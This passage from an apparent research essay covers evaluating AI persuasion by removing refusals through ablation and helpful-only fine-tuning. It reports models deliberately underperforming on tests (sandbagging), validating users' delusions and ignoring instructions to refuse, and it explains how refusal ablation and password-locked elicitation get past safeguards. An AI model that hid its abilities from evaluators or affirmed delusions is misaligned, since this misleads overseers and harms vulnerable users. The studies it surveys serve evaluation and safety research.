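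If a faulty template garbles the instructions in a persuasion test, the model may argue badly for reasons unrelated to ablation. Fafuła caught such a fault by comparing the exact text that each version of the model received. An evaluator using a model from a public website can make the same comparison.

Compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, can also make comparisons between models misleading. In an earlier pilot, Fafuła compared an original and an ablated model that had been compressed in different ways, and ablation seemed to remove low-confidence answers. With uncompressed models, ablated Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original.

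### Factual accuracy

Several studies have found losses of truthfulness. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, ablated a military model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. One ablated version answered 69.5% of sensitive military questions, up from 3.0%, but scored 13.0% lower than the original on TruthfulQA. The most heavily ablated version scored 21.8% lower. Scores on school mathematics did not change significantly in any version.

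This suggests that ablation can make a model less truthful without damaging its general abilities. But in a Gemma model that FitzGerald and colleagues also tested, the score fell slightly more on school mathematics (18.2%) than on TruthfulQA (17.1%).

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a contrast similar to the one in the military model. Ablation took 7.1 points off the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids popular misconceptions, while scores on three other general tests moved by at most one point. But the ablated model sanitised its source material in 3.7% of summaries, down from 12.3%, and this greater willingness to repeat unpleasant details could make its arguments more vivid.

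*What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* describes a test in which models wrote their own answers to the TruthfulQA questions, which is closer to arguing in a conversation than choosing from a list is. After ablation, the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% in a Qwen model and from 42.2% to 47.7% in a Llama model, but did not rise in a Gemma model. Many of Qwen's new errors were invented details in otherwise correct answers. Probes on Qwen's activations could still separate true from false statements about as well as before, so the model had probably not lost the underlying knowledge. These figures need replication, because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its ban on text written with language models.

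The military model's errors would be hard for a listener to notice. FitzGerald and colleagues examined questions that the original model answered correctly and a heavily ablated version did not. The ablated version reasoned at the same length as the original but was wrong more often.

An argument can therefore become less accurate while looking just as thorough. When the facts are against the assigned side, invented evidence may make the argument more convincing, and the score would then overstate the original model's skill. When the facts support that side, errors help less and may make a well-informed listener trust the model less. Refusal-free GPT-4o's accuracy fell most in this second situation, when it was debunking conspiracy theories.

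### Warmth and agreement

Training a model never to refuse can also change how it treats people. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a research training programme, examined five models. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and an ablated Qwen3.5 model. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests, even though the model's own developer made it.

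To measure warmth, the researchers had a user mention a painful event, such as a bereavement, and then ask about something else. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy and answered the question. Many helpful-only models answered without mentioning the event. Instructions stressing empathy restored some of the warmth.

A colder model would probably do worse in conversations about personal matters, where a listener may want to feel understood before considering an argument. The coldness might matter little in a debate about tax policy. Evaluators can partly offset it by asking for empathy in the instructions.

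Most of the helpful-only models also supported users who expressed delusions. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 was the one exception among the models the researchers named. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse can also lead it not to question absurd statements.

How such agreeableness affects a persuasion score depends on what the listener already believes. In APE, a model that agrees with the listener is no longer attempting to persuade. In the conspiracy experiments, however, a model might persuade undecided participants more effectively by eagerly endorsing their reasons for believing than by weighing those reasons carefully.

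Some refusal-free models behave strangely enough to put listeners off. Jinx often suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to ordinary questions. A helpful-only GPT-4o described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) was much milder, with a misalignment score of 7%, but further training on some harmless data raised that score as much as threefold. An evaluator who trains a helpful-only model further to make it more persuasive could accidentally make its behaviour worse.

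### Keeping to an assigned side

A model that argues for a position may retract it when questioned. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when the user asked about harmful answers they had given, and called the answers inappropriate. In a persuasion test, a sceptical listener might prompt the same reaction by asking whether the model believes what it wrote. A retraction would probably undo some of the persuasion, even if the conversation still counted as an attempt to persuade.

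Ablation can also change which side a model favours when nobody assigns it one. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two models with their ablated versions on questions about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen killings. The models answered yes or no to each statement in a pair. One statement was consistent with Taiwan's constitutional position or the record of 1989, and the other gave the Chinese government's position.

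In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, ablation mainly increased the tendency to say yes. When the model was asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, its probability of answering "yes" rose from 0.22 before ablation to 0.51 after. But its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60. An evaluator who asked only one of these questions would have mistaken a general tendency to agree for a change of opinion.

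Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next changed its answers after refusal ablation. In Traditional Chinese, its average probability of agreeing with the Chinese government's statements fell from 0.59 to 0.33. The ablated version still usually agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Ablation may not explain the whole shift, because the ablated version also stored many of the altered weights at higher precision.

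In the helpful-only study, ablating refusals in Qwen3.5 raised the share of its answers on sensitive subjects that repeated the government's position from 72.5% to 96.5% when the model reasoned before answering. The combined share of refusals and answers repeating that position hardly changed, from 93.5% to 96.5%, so ablation had in effect replaced refusals with pro-government answers. If a model argued for the government's position in a persuasion test when assigned the opposite side, it could score lower than if it had refused.

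Clear instructions may prevent this. Ko gave the ablated Qwen3.8 four sentences that described Taiwan as sovereign and told it not to state Beijing's claims as fact. On a scale from −1 for the Chinese government's position to +1 for Taiwan's, its scores on three versions of the questions had ranged from −0.15 to +0.20. With the instructions, they ranged from +0.93 to +0.97, so the model could take a side that contradicted its usual answers. But Ko did not give the original model the same instructions, so the experiment does not show whether ablation made the model easier or harder to direct. Answering yes or no is also much easier than defending a position against objections.

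Fine-tuning can make a model more one-sided, particularly if the training answers are arguments. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about a thousand truthful arguments about harmless subjects, then ran APE without telling the model to persuade anyone.

| Topic | Unprompted attempts: original | Unprompted attempts: trained |
|---|---|---|
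| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The original model tended to acknowledge both sides, while the trained one often picked a side and argued for it. Training on harmless persuasion therefore made the model more likely to promote harmful ideas without being asked. An evaluator who trained a model on similar answers to remove its refusals might get a higher persuasion score partly because the model had stopped giving balanced replies.

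Chang and colleagues' results come from one small model, and they did not set out to remove refusals. They counted persuasion attempts but did not measure whether those attempts would change anyone's mind. They also counted only arguments for the listed statements, so they would record no attempt if a model argued passionately against a conspiracy theory.

Training on malicious answers had more extreme effects, and their direction depended on the topic. It raised unprompted attempts to promote plainly harmful acts from 0% to 82% and lowered attempts to promote harmless facts from 91% to 6%.

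Chang and colleagues also added directions to the model's activations, including one derived from persuasion attempts, but this did not reliably make the model more likely to persuade unprompted. This fits the view that changing activations has less effect than training on how a model argues, though adding a direction may have different effects from deleting one.

### Instructions about strategy

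Instructing a model to use a good strategy can raise its persuasion score considerably. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to focus on facts and evidence was effective. A model that could no longer follow that instruction would lose about a fifth of its persuasive effect, even if it were still willing to argue.

Standard tests suggest that ablation usually does little harm. In the model from the criminal law study, the score for following instructions changed by at most one point. The score rose by 4.4% in the version of the military model that answered 69.5% of sensitive questions, but fell by 8.0% in the Gemma model that FitzGerald and colleagues tested. In the stock experiment, both ablated models always formatted their answers correctly, but ablated Gemma was less precise. When it had to name an event that would change its decision, it gave a specific price or level in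 85% of its answers, down from 95%.

Standard instruction-following tests use instructions that are easy to check, such as mentioning a keyword a certain number of times. Arguing from evidence or from the listener's own values takes more judgment, and the model has to keep doing it for a whole conversation. A model could pass the tests and still be worse at this than before.

In tests, most helpful-only models continued to help when instructed to refuse harmful requests, although they could follow other instructions. This need not affect a persuasion test that asks the model to comply, but it could affect one that sets limits, such as an instruction to argue truthfully or avoid manipulation. If the model ignored the limit, its score would include tactics the evaluator meant to exclude.

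Helpful-only Opus 4.5 also deliberately underperformed in arithmetic much more often than the ordinary version did when researchers gave it a goal and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The same behaviour in a persuasion test would make the model look less skilled than it is.

### How character training repaired some side effects

To find the cause of these problems, the researchers studying helpful-only models trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, using mathematics problems to preserve their general abilities. These models showed regret, excessive agreement and other faults seen in the existing helpful-only models. Training on the same amount of harmless data did not make models comply with harmful requests or cause severe misalignment, so the compliant answers probably caused the faults.

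The researchers then tried character training. They wrote a description of an assistant that complies willingly and can explain why, and trained models on conversations about it. They also trained some of these models on invented documents based on the description. Compared with models trained only to comply, the character-trained models showed less misalignment and regret, were better at refusing when instructed to, and repeated the Chinese government's position less often.

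The models still often validated delusions, and a version of Haiku trained on the documents still answered distressed users without acknowledging their distress. Training on the documents also made deliberate underperformance more common. Character training could therefore make a model's arguments more consistent without restoring the original model's manner.

One commenter on the study, who had spent a week comparing ablation with fine-tuning, found ablation "quite surgical" because it preserved the model's original tendencies, though it left some refusals. The commenter reported that fine-tuning gave fuller compliance but caused some misalignment, much more of it when the training answers sounded obedient or enthusiastic than when they were neutral. The commenter gave no figures, but the description of ablation is consistent with the small average losses that Young measured after ablation.

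### Why the bias has no fixed sign

Removing a model's refusals can have side effects that make it less persuasive, such as incoherent arguments, retractions and ignored instructions. Other side effects may make it more persuasive. Invented evidence may convince people who can't check it, and a model that expresses less doubt may seem more authoritative. The refusal-free model's score is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the original's skill, since it could exceed what the original would have achieved if it had been willing to argue.

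Opposite side effects can also cancel out. Suppose the original model's arguments would move people 12 points. If removing refusals lowers the score by 3 points through muddled reasoning and raises it by 3 through invented evidence, the model will still score 12. The evaluator might conclude that only the refusals had changed, although the model now persuades people in a different way. On a topic where listeners know the facts, the invented evidence might add nothing, and the score would fall to 9.

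Ablation can improve performance on tasks with no obvious connection to refusal. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Ablation improved detection in all five models, with the largest gains ranging from 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points. Deleting a random direction generally gave no improvement. The measure subtracts false alarms, so a greater tendency to say yes does not explain the gains. A higher persuasion score after ablation might likewise reflect more than the loss of refusals.

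The balance also depends on how much of the refusal an evaluator removes. The military model illustrates this if its answer rate on sensitive questions stands in for attempt rate and its accuracy on military tasks stands in for skill. The version that answered 69.5% of questions kept 98.0% of the original's accuracy, which gives 0.695 × 0.980 = 0.68. A more heavily ablated version answered 89.6% and kept 91.5% of the accuracy, which raises the product to 0.82. The most heavily ablated version answered only 82.7% and kept 65.8%, which lowers the product to 0.54.

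The bias can go either way, so an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a standard margin to every score measured with refusals removed. Testing the same modified model might overestimate the original's skill at promoting a false claim and underestimate its skill at defending a true one.

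## Why a model without refusals may still fall short of its maximum

Even if removing refusals had no side effects, the resulting model could still be less persuasive than a determined user could make it. Its score also depends on its instructions, on whether someone picks the best of several drafts, and on how well its later training taught it to argue.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the size of these influences in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain (42,357 different people, since some joined more than once) and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions and any extra training, so they could estimate each one's effect separately.

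| Change | Average gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Instructions to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
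| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |

The pretraining figure comes from a trend across models, and the others from direct comparisons. None of these gains required removing refusals. For comparison, refusal-free GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 1.7 points more than the standard version.

### Models that never had safety training

Ten of the 19 models were open base models that the researchers trained into assistants on example conversations with refusals filtered out. These models had never gone through a developer's safety training, so the researchers had none to undo.

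If refusals were the main limit on persuasion, models without them should do at least as well as safety-trained ones. The study's supplement includes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B with the same pretraining, which allows a direct check. The version with only conversational training moved people 6.3 points, while Alibaba's own chat version moved them 8.7. The difference is 2.4 points, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.8 to 4.0.

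Alibaba's later training therefore seems to have added more persuasive skill than any refusals took away. An evaluator who treated the first version's result as an upper bound would have set that bound 28% below what the released model achieved. The comparison covers only one pair of models and ten mainstream policy issues that models are unlikely to refuse to discuss. The first version could be the more persuasive one on topics that Alibaba's version declines to discuss.

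Without any extra help, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points and the March 2025 version moved them 11.8. If removing refusals had added 1.7 points to the older version, as in the conspiracy experiments, it would still have scored below the newer one with its safeguards in place.

### Imitating good conversations

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They selected about 9,000 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than expected, given their initial opinion, their background and the issue. They then trained two Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, to imitate the persuader.

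This added 0.26 points on average (*p* = 0.23, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.69), so any benefit was small. One possible reason is that how much people change their opinions depends heavily on the person and on chance. Many of the selected conversations may have paired an ordinary argument with an easily persuaded listener, in which case the models learned to write ordinary arguments.

Light fine-tuning to remove refusals also trains a model to imitate examples. If training on 9,000 successful conversations barely made these models more persuasive, a few dozen compliant answers are unlikely to bring a model to its maximum.

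### Choosing among replies

Selecting among candidate replies worked much better. The researchers trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

| Persuasive effect | No extra training | Imitation | Selection | Both |
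|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

With selection, the smaller Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment.

Selecting the best of several replies does not change the persuading model's weights, so the model could already write the better ones. A test that uses only the first reply at each turn therefore underestimates the model's skill, even when the model never refuses.

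A simple calculation shows what the gain depends on. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's possible replies has a standard deviation of σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with true persuasiveness. If both follow normal distributions, choosing the highest-scoring of *k* replies gives an expected gain of:

gain = ρ × σ × *m*ₖ

Here *m*ₖ is the average maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.63 for 12 replies, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Under these assumptions, choosing from 100 replies instead of 12 would increase the gain by about half, from 2.3 points to 3.6 for the open models. The real increase could be smaller, because reward models can be least reliable on the unusual replies that score highest.

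A small spread σ may explain why selection added only 0.63 points to companies' finished models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The researchers also had the reward model choose only among replies written under the same instructions. They expect selection to work better across replies written under different instructions, so they regard their results as a likely lower bound on what selection can do.

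The correlation ρ depends on good data about how people respond, and few evaluators can afford tens of thousands of human conversations. They could train a reward model on simulated listeners instead, but it might then favour replies that persuade only the simulation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models simply told to play a listener do not change their beliefs over a conversation as people do. These models scored 64 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference. A simulator designed to update its beliefs by the rules of probability scored 81, so better substitutes may be possible.

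### Finding the right instructions

The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values or cite what other people believe. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect by 27% over the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Two well-known strategies did worse than no strategy. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's own views, lowered the effect by 1.5 points, and appeals to moral values lowered it by 0.8. The best and worst instructions therefore differed by 3.8 points, more than any single change in the table above. An evaluator who removed every refusal but instructed the models to use deep canvassing, which has a good record among human campaigners, would have considerably underestimated how persuasive they could be.

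The best instructions also helped some models more than others. The newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained more from focusing on facts than the older GPT-4o did. An evaluator therefore can't measure the gain from a prompt on one model and add it to another model's score.

### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the successful changes led models to make more factual claims. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and for 75% among companies' finished models.

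The figure of 0.30 points per claim is an average and predicts individual results poorly. In the third experiment, models made 21.8 claims when told to focus on facts and 4.3 under the basic instructions. At that rate, the difference should have added 5.2 points, but it added 2.8. In the open models, selection added only 1.15 claims, worth about 0.35 points, yet the effect rose by 2.32 points. The reward model must have been favoring other qualities as well, perhaps how well a reply answered the listener.

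The gains in persuasion usually came with losses in accuracy. When told to focus on facts, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's. Selection reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitation training, which did not reliably improve persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

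False claims do not seem to have caused the gains. The larger Llama model made slightly more inaccurate claims when told to invent evidence, but its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. A model that produces many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong. Permission to lie therefore can't replace good instructions in a test of maximum persuasion, at least on ordinary policy issues. It may matter more when the facts contradict the assigned position, as when GPT-4o had to promote conspiracy theories truthfully.

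### Beating human experts without a maximum effort

In the 2026 study mentioned at the start, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

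The models were more persuasive than every group. They moved opinions 5.9 points more than the canvassers and 4.6 to 6.0 points more than the debaters, depending on the analysis. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This coaching raised their effect by one point, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers used a fairly simple elicitation method, telling released models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, to focus on facts and evidence. They had found in 2025 that this strategy worked best, but with older models, so a different one might suit the newer models better. Outperforming experts is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its own limit.

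The best strategy also depends on the goal, so an upper bound on changes of opinion may not apply to changes in behaviour. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Earlier work had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the researchers told the model to explain what an individual donation would achieve. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person over a control group, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

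A model's persuasiveness also depends on how much it can write and how quickly it can reply. The models normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. When the researchers held them to the debaters' typical length and speed, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The models were then no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A test that limits a model to short messages, perhaps to make it resemble a person on social media, could badly underestimate how persuasive it can be in an open-ended chat.

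### What an upper-bound claim needs

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining the best options. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information would be most persuasive, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points.

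Evaluators often try many combinations and report the highest score, which is probably too high because the winning combination usually benefited from some luck. The researchers removed most of this bias by making each prediction without using the conversation it applied to.

The 15.9-point effect came from the best combinations tested, so it doesn't set a limit on what was possible. A year later, released models with one set of instructions and no reply selection averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments of the 2026 study. The comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed, but ordinary use of new models had nearly as large an effect as the best combinations with old ones.

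Evaluators need to do more than remove refusals before they can call a model's score an upper-bound estimate. They should test several strong strategies on that model for the outcome they care about, then confirm the best one with new participants. They should also let the model write several replies and choose among them. This selection may reduce refusals, since a reward model would probably give them low scores. Evaluators should therefore record the attempt rate with and without selection.

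A model may also fall short of its maximum because it lacks tools. The 2025 experiments did not test persuaders that could search the web, check a claim or look up a listener's public posts. Search might supply more specific and recent facts, which could make a model more persuasive and more accurate. Evaluators who expect real users to have such tools need to include them in their tests.

Finally, an upper-bound claim should state the resources it assumes, because someone with more might always do better. These include the number of strategies tried, the number of candidate replies per turn, the human conversations used to train the reward model, and the tools available. An evaluator could then claim, for example, that a model is unlikely to move opinions by more than 16 points for anyone who tries up to eight strategies and chooses among up to 20 replies per turn. That claim would not cover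 a group that can generate 100 replies per turn or has a much larger set of human conversations.

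## Testing whether the recovered skill is the original skill

If a model has always refused a task, nobody has an original score for that task. An evaluator who removes the refusals and measures an effect of 10 points can't tell whether the model's skill was always at that level or was at 12 points until the removal procedure damaged it. Kowal and colleagues report that their fine-tuned GPT-4o stayed about as persuasive as the original, but they could compare the two only on topics that the original was willing to argue about.

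### Hiding a skill on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a skill the model already shows. They measure the skill, train the model to refuse the task, remove the refusals and measure again. A perfect removal would recover the original score.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, applied this known-answer design to 1,000 school mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse one of the two subjects, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning them on refusals. A fine-tuned version with 70 billion parameters refused 95.5% of the mathematics problems. The researchers then tried eight methods of getting past the refusals and calculated the share of the original accuracy that each one lost:

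tax = (original − recovered) / original

If a model originally answers 80% of questions correctly and 60% after recovery, the tax is 25%, because it has lost a quarter of its original accuracy. The recovered score counts only questions that the model answers, so remaining refusals do not lower it. They could still inflate it if the model refuses mostly hard questions, making the method seem to preserve more skill than it does.

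Fine-tuning the models to answer again reduced their accuracy only slightly, but some prompt-based methods reduced it by up to 92%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, one of these methods lowered accuracy in mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. A method's success at getting past refusals had no clear relationship with the loss of accuracy. The loss did not shrink with larger models or grow with harder problems.

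The refusal training did not cause these losses. A model trained to refuse mathematics scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% before the training. When the researchers produced the refusals with an instruction, a second instruction cancelling the first restored full accuracy.

A high attempt rate after refusal removal is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its persuasion skill. The fine-tuning result is encouraging, but the researchers retrained the models on correct answers in the same subjects. That training may have removed refusals and also taught some mathematics or biology, which would hide any damage. The researchers did not test refusal-direction ablation.

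### Skills locked behind a password

Models can also hide a skill by doing a task badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, simulated this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much skill there is to recover without it.

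In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden skill. Recovery on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

The task closest to persuasion was explaining why a piece of code was wrong. A few examples helped considerably, but even many examples did not bring the model up to its score with the password. The researchers think this is because the model originally learned the skill through reinforcement learning, which produced better explanations than the reference explanations used to recover it. When they used the strong model's explanations instead, the model recovered almost completely.

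Evaluators of suppressed persuasion skill can't get training answers from the original model, because it won't write the arguments they need, so they often use a weaker model's answers instead. In the password experiments, training on a weaker model's answers usually raised performance above the weaker model's own level but left it below the score with the password.

Reinforcement learning can work without examples if evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones, but the locked model has to produce some good answers for the training to reward. Reinforcement learning often failed in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject.

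### Later tests of fine-tuning and ablation

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more recovery methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the 2025 study found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, but adding a direction to the model's activations could not. Only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

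Le and colleagues revisited the question with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Share of the hidden skill recovered, by model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% |
| Setting a direction to its unlocked value | 94–101% |
| Deleting the direction | 6–101% |
| Adding random noise | 0–3% |

Deleting the direction, which is the same operation as refusal-direction ablation, can fail to unlock a model. In one model, the activations had a component of −28 along the direction when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the component was moved from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way, and then jumped. Deletion sets the component to 0, which is too low to unlock this model. In another model, whose unlocked value happened to be near 0, deletion recovered 77% of the skill on average.

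The direction also depended on how the researchers hid the skill. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced nearly perpendicular directions, and ablating the direction found for prompting recovered almost none of the skill when it had been hidden by fine-tuning. Successfully ablating refusals that researchers added is therefore limited evidence that ablation would work on refusals from a developer's own training.

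*The Elicitation Game* also introduced a harder test, the circuit-broken model. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this model is trained so that both its internal representations and its output change when the password is missing. Le and colleagues built such a model, and no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of its hidden skill.

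When Le and colleagues looked only at the choice of answer letter, setting the direction seemed to recover 89% of the skill in the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. But the model's text was often incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%. This is another reason not to judge persuasion skill by multiple-choice scores.

### Recovering too much or nothing

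Fine-tuning can also add performance that was never hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid skills, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Fine-tuning on one correct example of a task recovered the full performance of every model that hid a skill, but it also raised some scores by about 10 points in models that hid nothing.

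One locked model gained about 35 points on a computer security task after this training, but entering its password raised its score by only 13 points. An evaluator who treated the whole gain as hidden skill would have overestimated that skill by a factor of almost three.

The researchers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals dropped almost to zero, but the hidden skills did not return, and most scores fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden skills by this method. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. If a model holds back its persuasion skill without refusing, training it on unrelated harmful requests may therefore stop its refusals without making it more persuasive.

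### Separating recovery from the effects of extra training

Any extra training can change a model's score, whatever the training examples contain. The control is therefore a model that receives the same amount of fine-tuning on neutral data, like a sham treatment in a medical trial, which has everything except the active ingredient.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on finding security flaws in code, before and after fine-tuning them on a weaker model's replies to unrelated chat requests.

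| Model | Hard flaws found before | Hard flaws found after |
|---|---|---|
| Never locked | 71.2% | 32.0% |
| Password-locked | 0.7% | 31.4% |

The locked model's score after training was less than half of the original model's 71.2%. Almost all of this shortfall comes from the training itself rather than from incomplete recovery, because the same training lowered the never-locked model to 32.0%. The test had only 51 hard flaws, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

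The locked model's improvement also shows that neutral data can remove a lock. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained a model to follow hidden instructions, which it did in 81.8% of cases. After fine-tuning on 500 ordinary chat examples, it did so in about 8%. A commenter suggested that the model had forgotten a new, specialised habit, and that changes to something it already knew might last longer. When Basani tested an edited belief, it lasted longer, but the model's agreement with it still fell from 77% to 29%.

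Refusals can be just as fragile. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on several harmless datasets using low-rank updates. Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, and two other instruction datasets did so in 18 and 15 runs. Data for specific tasks, such as school mathematics, mostly did not. Sham fine-tuning on task data is therefore less likely to change refusals by accident, though training on mathematics problems still weakened one model's refusals.

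### A proposed five-arm test for persuasion

No published study appears to have used the known-answer design to test persuasion on people. A study could do so on harmless policy topics, where the original model almost always argues when asked. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five versions of the same model.

| Arm | Preparation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Gives the known answer |
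| Locked | Trained to refuse to argue about the topics | Shows that the refusals work |
| Recovered by fine-tuning | Locked, then lightly fine-tuned | Measures what fine-tuning restores |
| Recovered by ablation | Locked, then ablated | Measures what ablation restores |
| Sham | Original, fine-tuned on neutral data | Measures the effect of extra training |

Suppose the original model moves people 12 points, the fine-tuned version 10, the ablated version 11.5 and the sham 10.5. The loss is then 17% for fine-tuning and 4% for ablation. The sham loses 12.5% without learning to refuse, so most of the loss from fine-tuning would come from extra training in general. A real experiment would also need a control group that talks about something neutral, because the percentage loss depends on the size of the original's effect.

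The recovery training should use the kind of answers that evaluators could obtain for a skill they had never seen. Answers written by the original model would make the test too easy. The training answers should also cover different topics from the conversations with participants, so that the model can't repeat arguments it has just learned.

Training a model to refuse could itself damage the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that models trained to have a hidden behaviour often followed instructions less well, even when their general knowledge scores barely changed. One model's share of correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. One of that model's developers replied that they had trained it without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Another commenter thought most of the other changes were predictable given the behaviours the models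 had learned.

A password that switches off the trained refusals would let the researchers measure the locked model's skill before trying to recover it. They could then distinguish damage caused by locking from damage caused by recovery. But the password would also make the test less realistic, because password-locked skills may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, as Taylor and colleagues warn.

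Some checks do not need participants. Researchers can count how often each version tries to persuade, and they can fine-tune a second copy of the locked model on the neutral data to see whether that alone restores its willingness to persuade. They can also measure how far each version has moved from the original. Young took the original model's answers to 350 harmless requests and averaged, over every token, the log of the original model's probability minus the log of the modified model's. A large average would indicate that a version had changed substantially, and researchers could learn this before paying for thousands of conversations.

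### Showing that two versions are equally persuasive

A small experiment may find no significant difference between two versions even if one is much more persuasive, so a nonsignificant result does not show that they are equally persuasive. In equivalence testing, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They conclude that the versions are equivalent only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

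This takes many participants because people's opinions change by very different amounts. To detect a difference of δ points between two arms, the number of people needed in each is:

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion change. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, *z*₂ is 0.84. If σ is 20 points and δ is 2 points:

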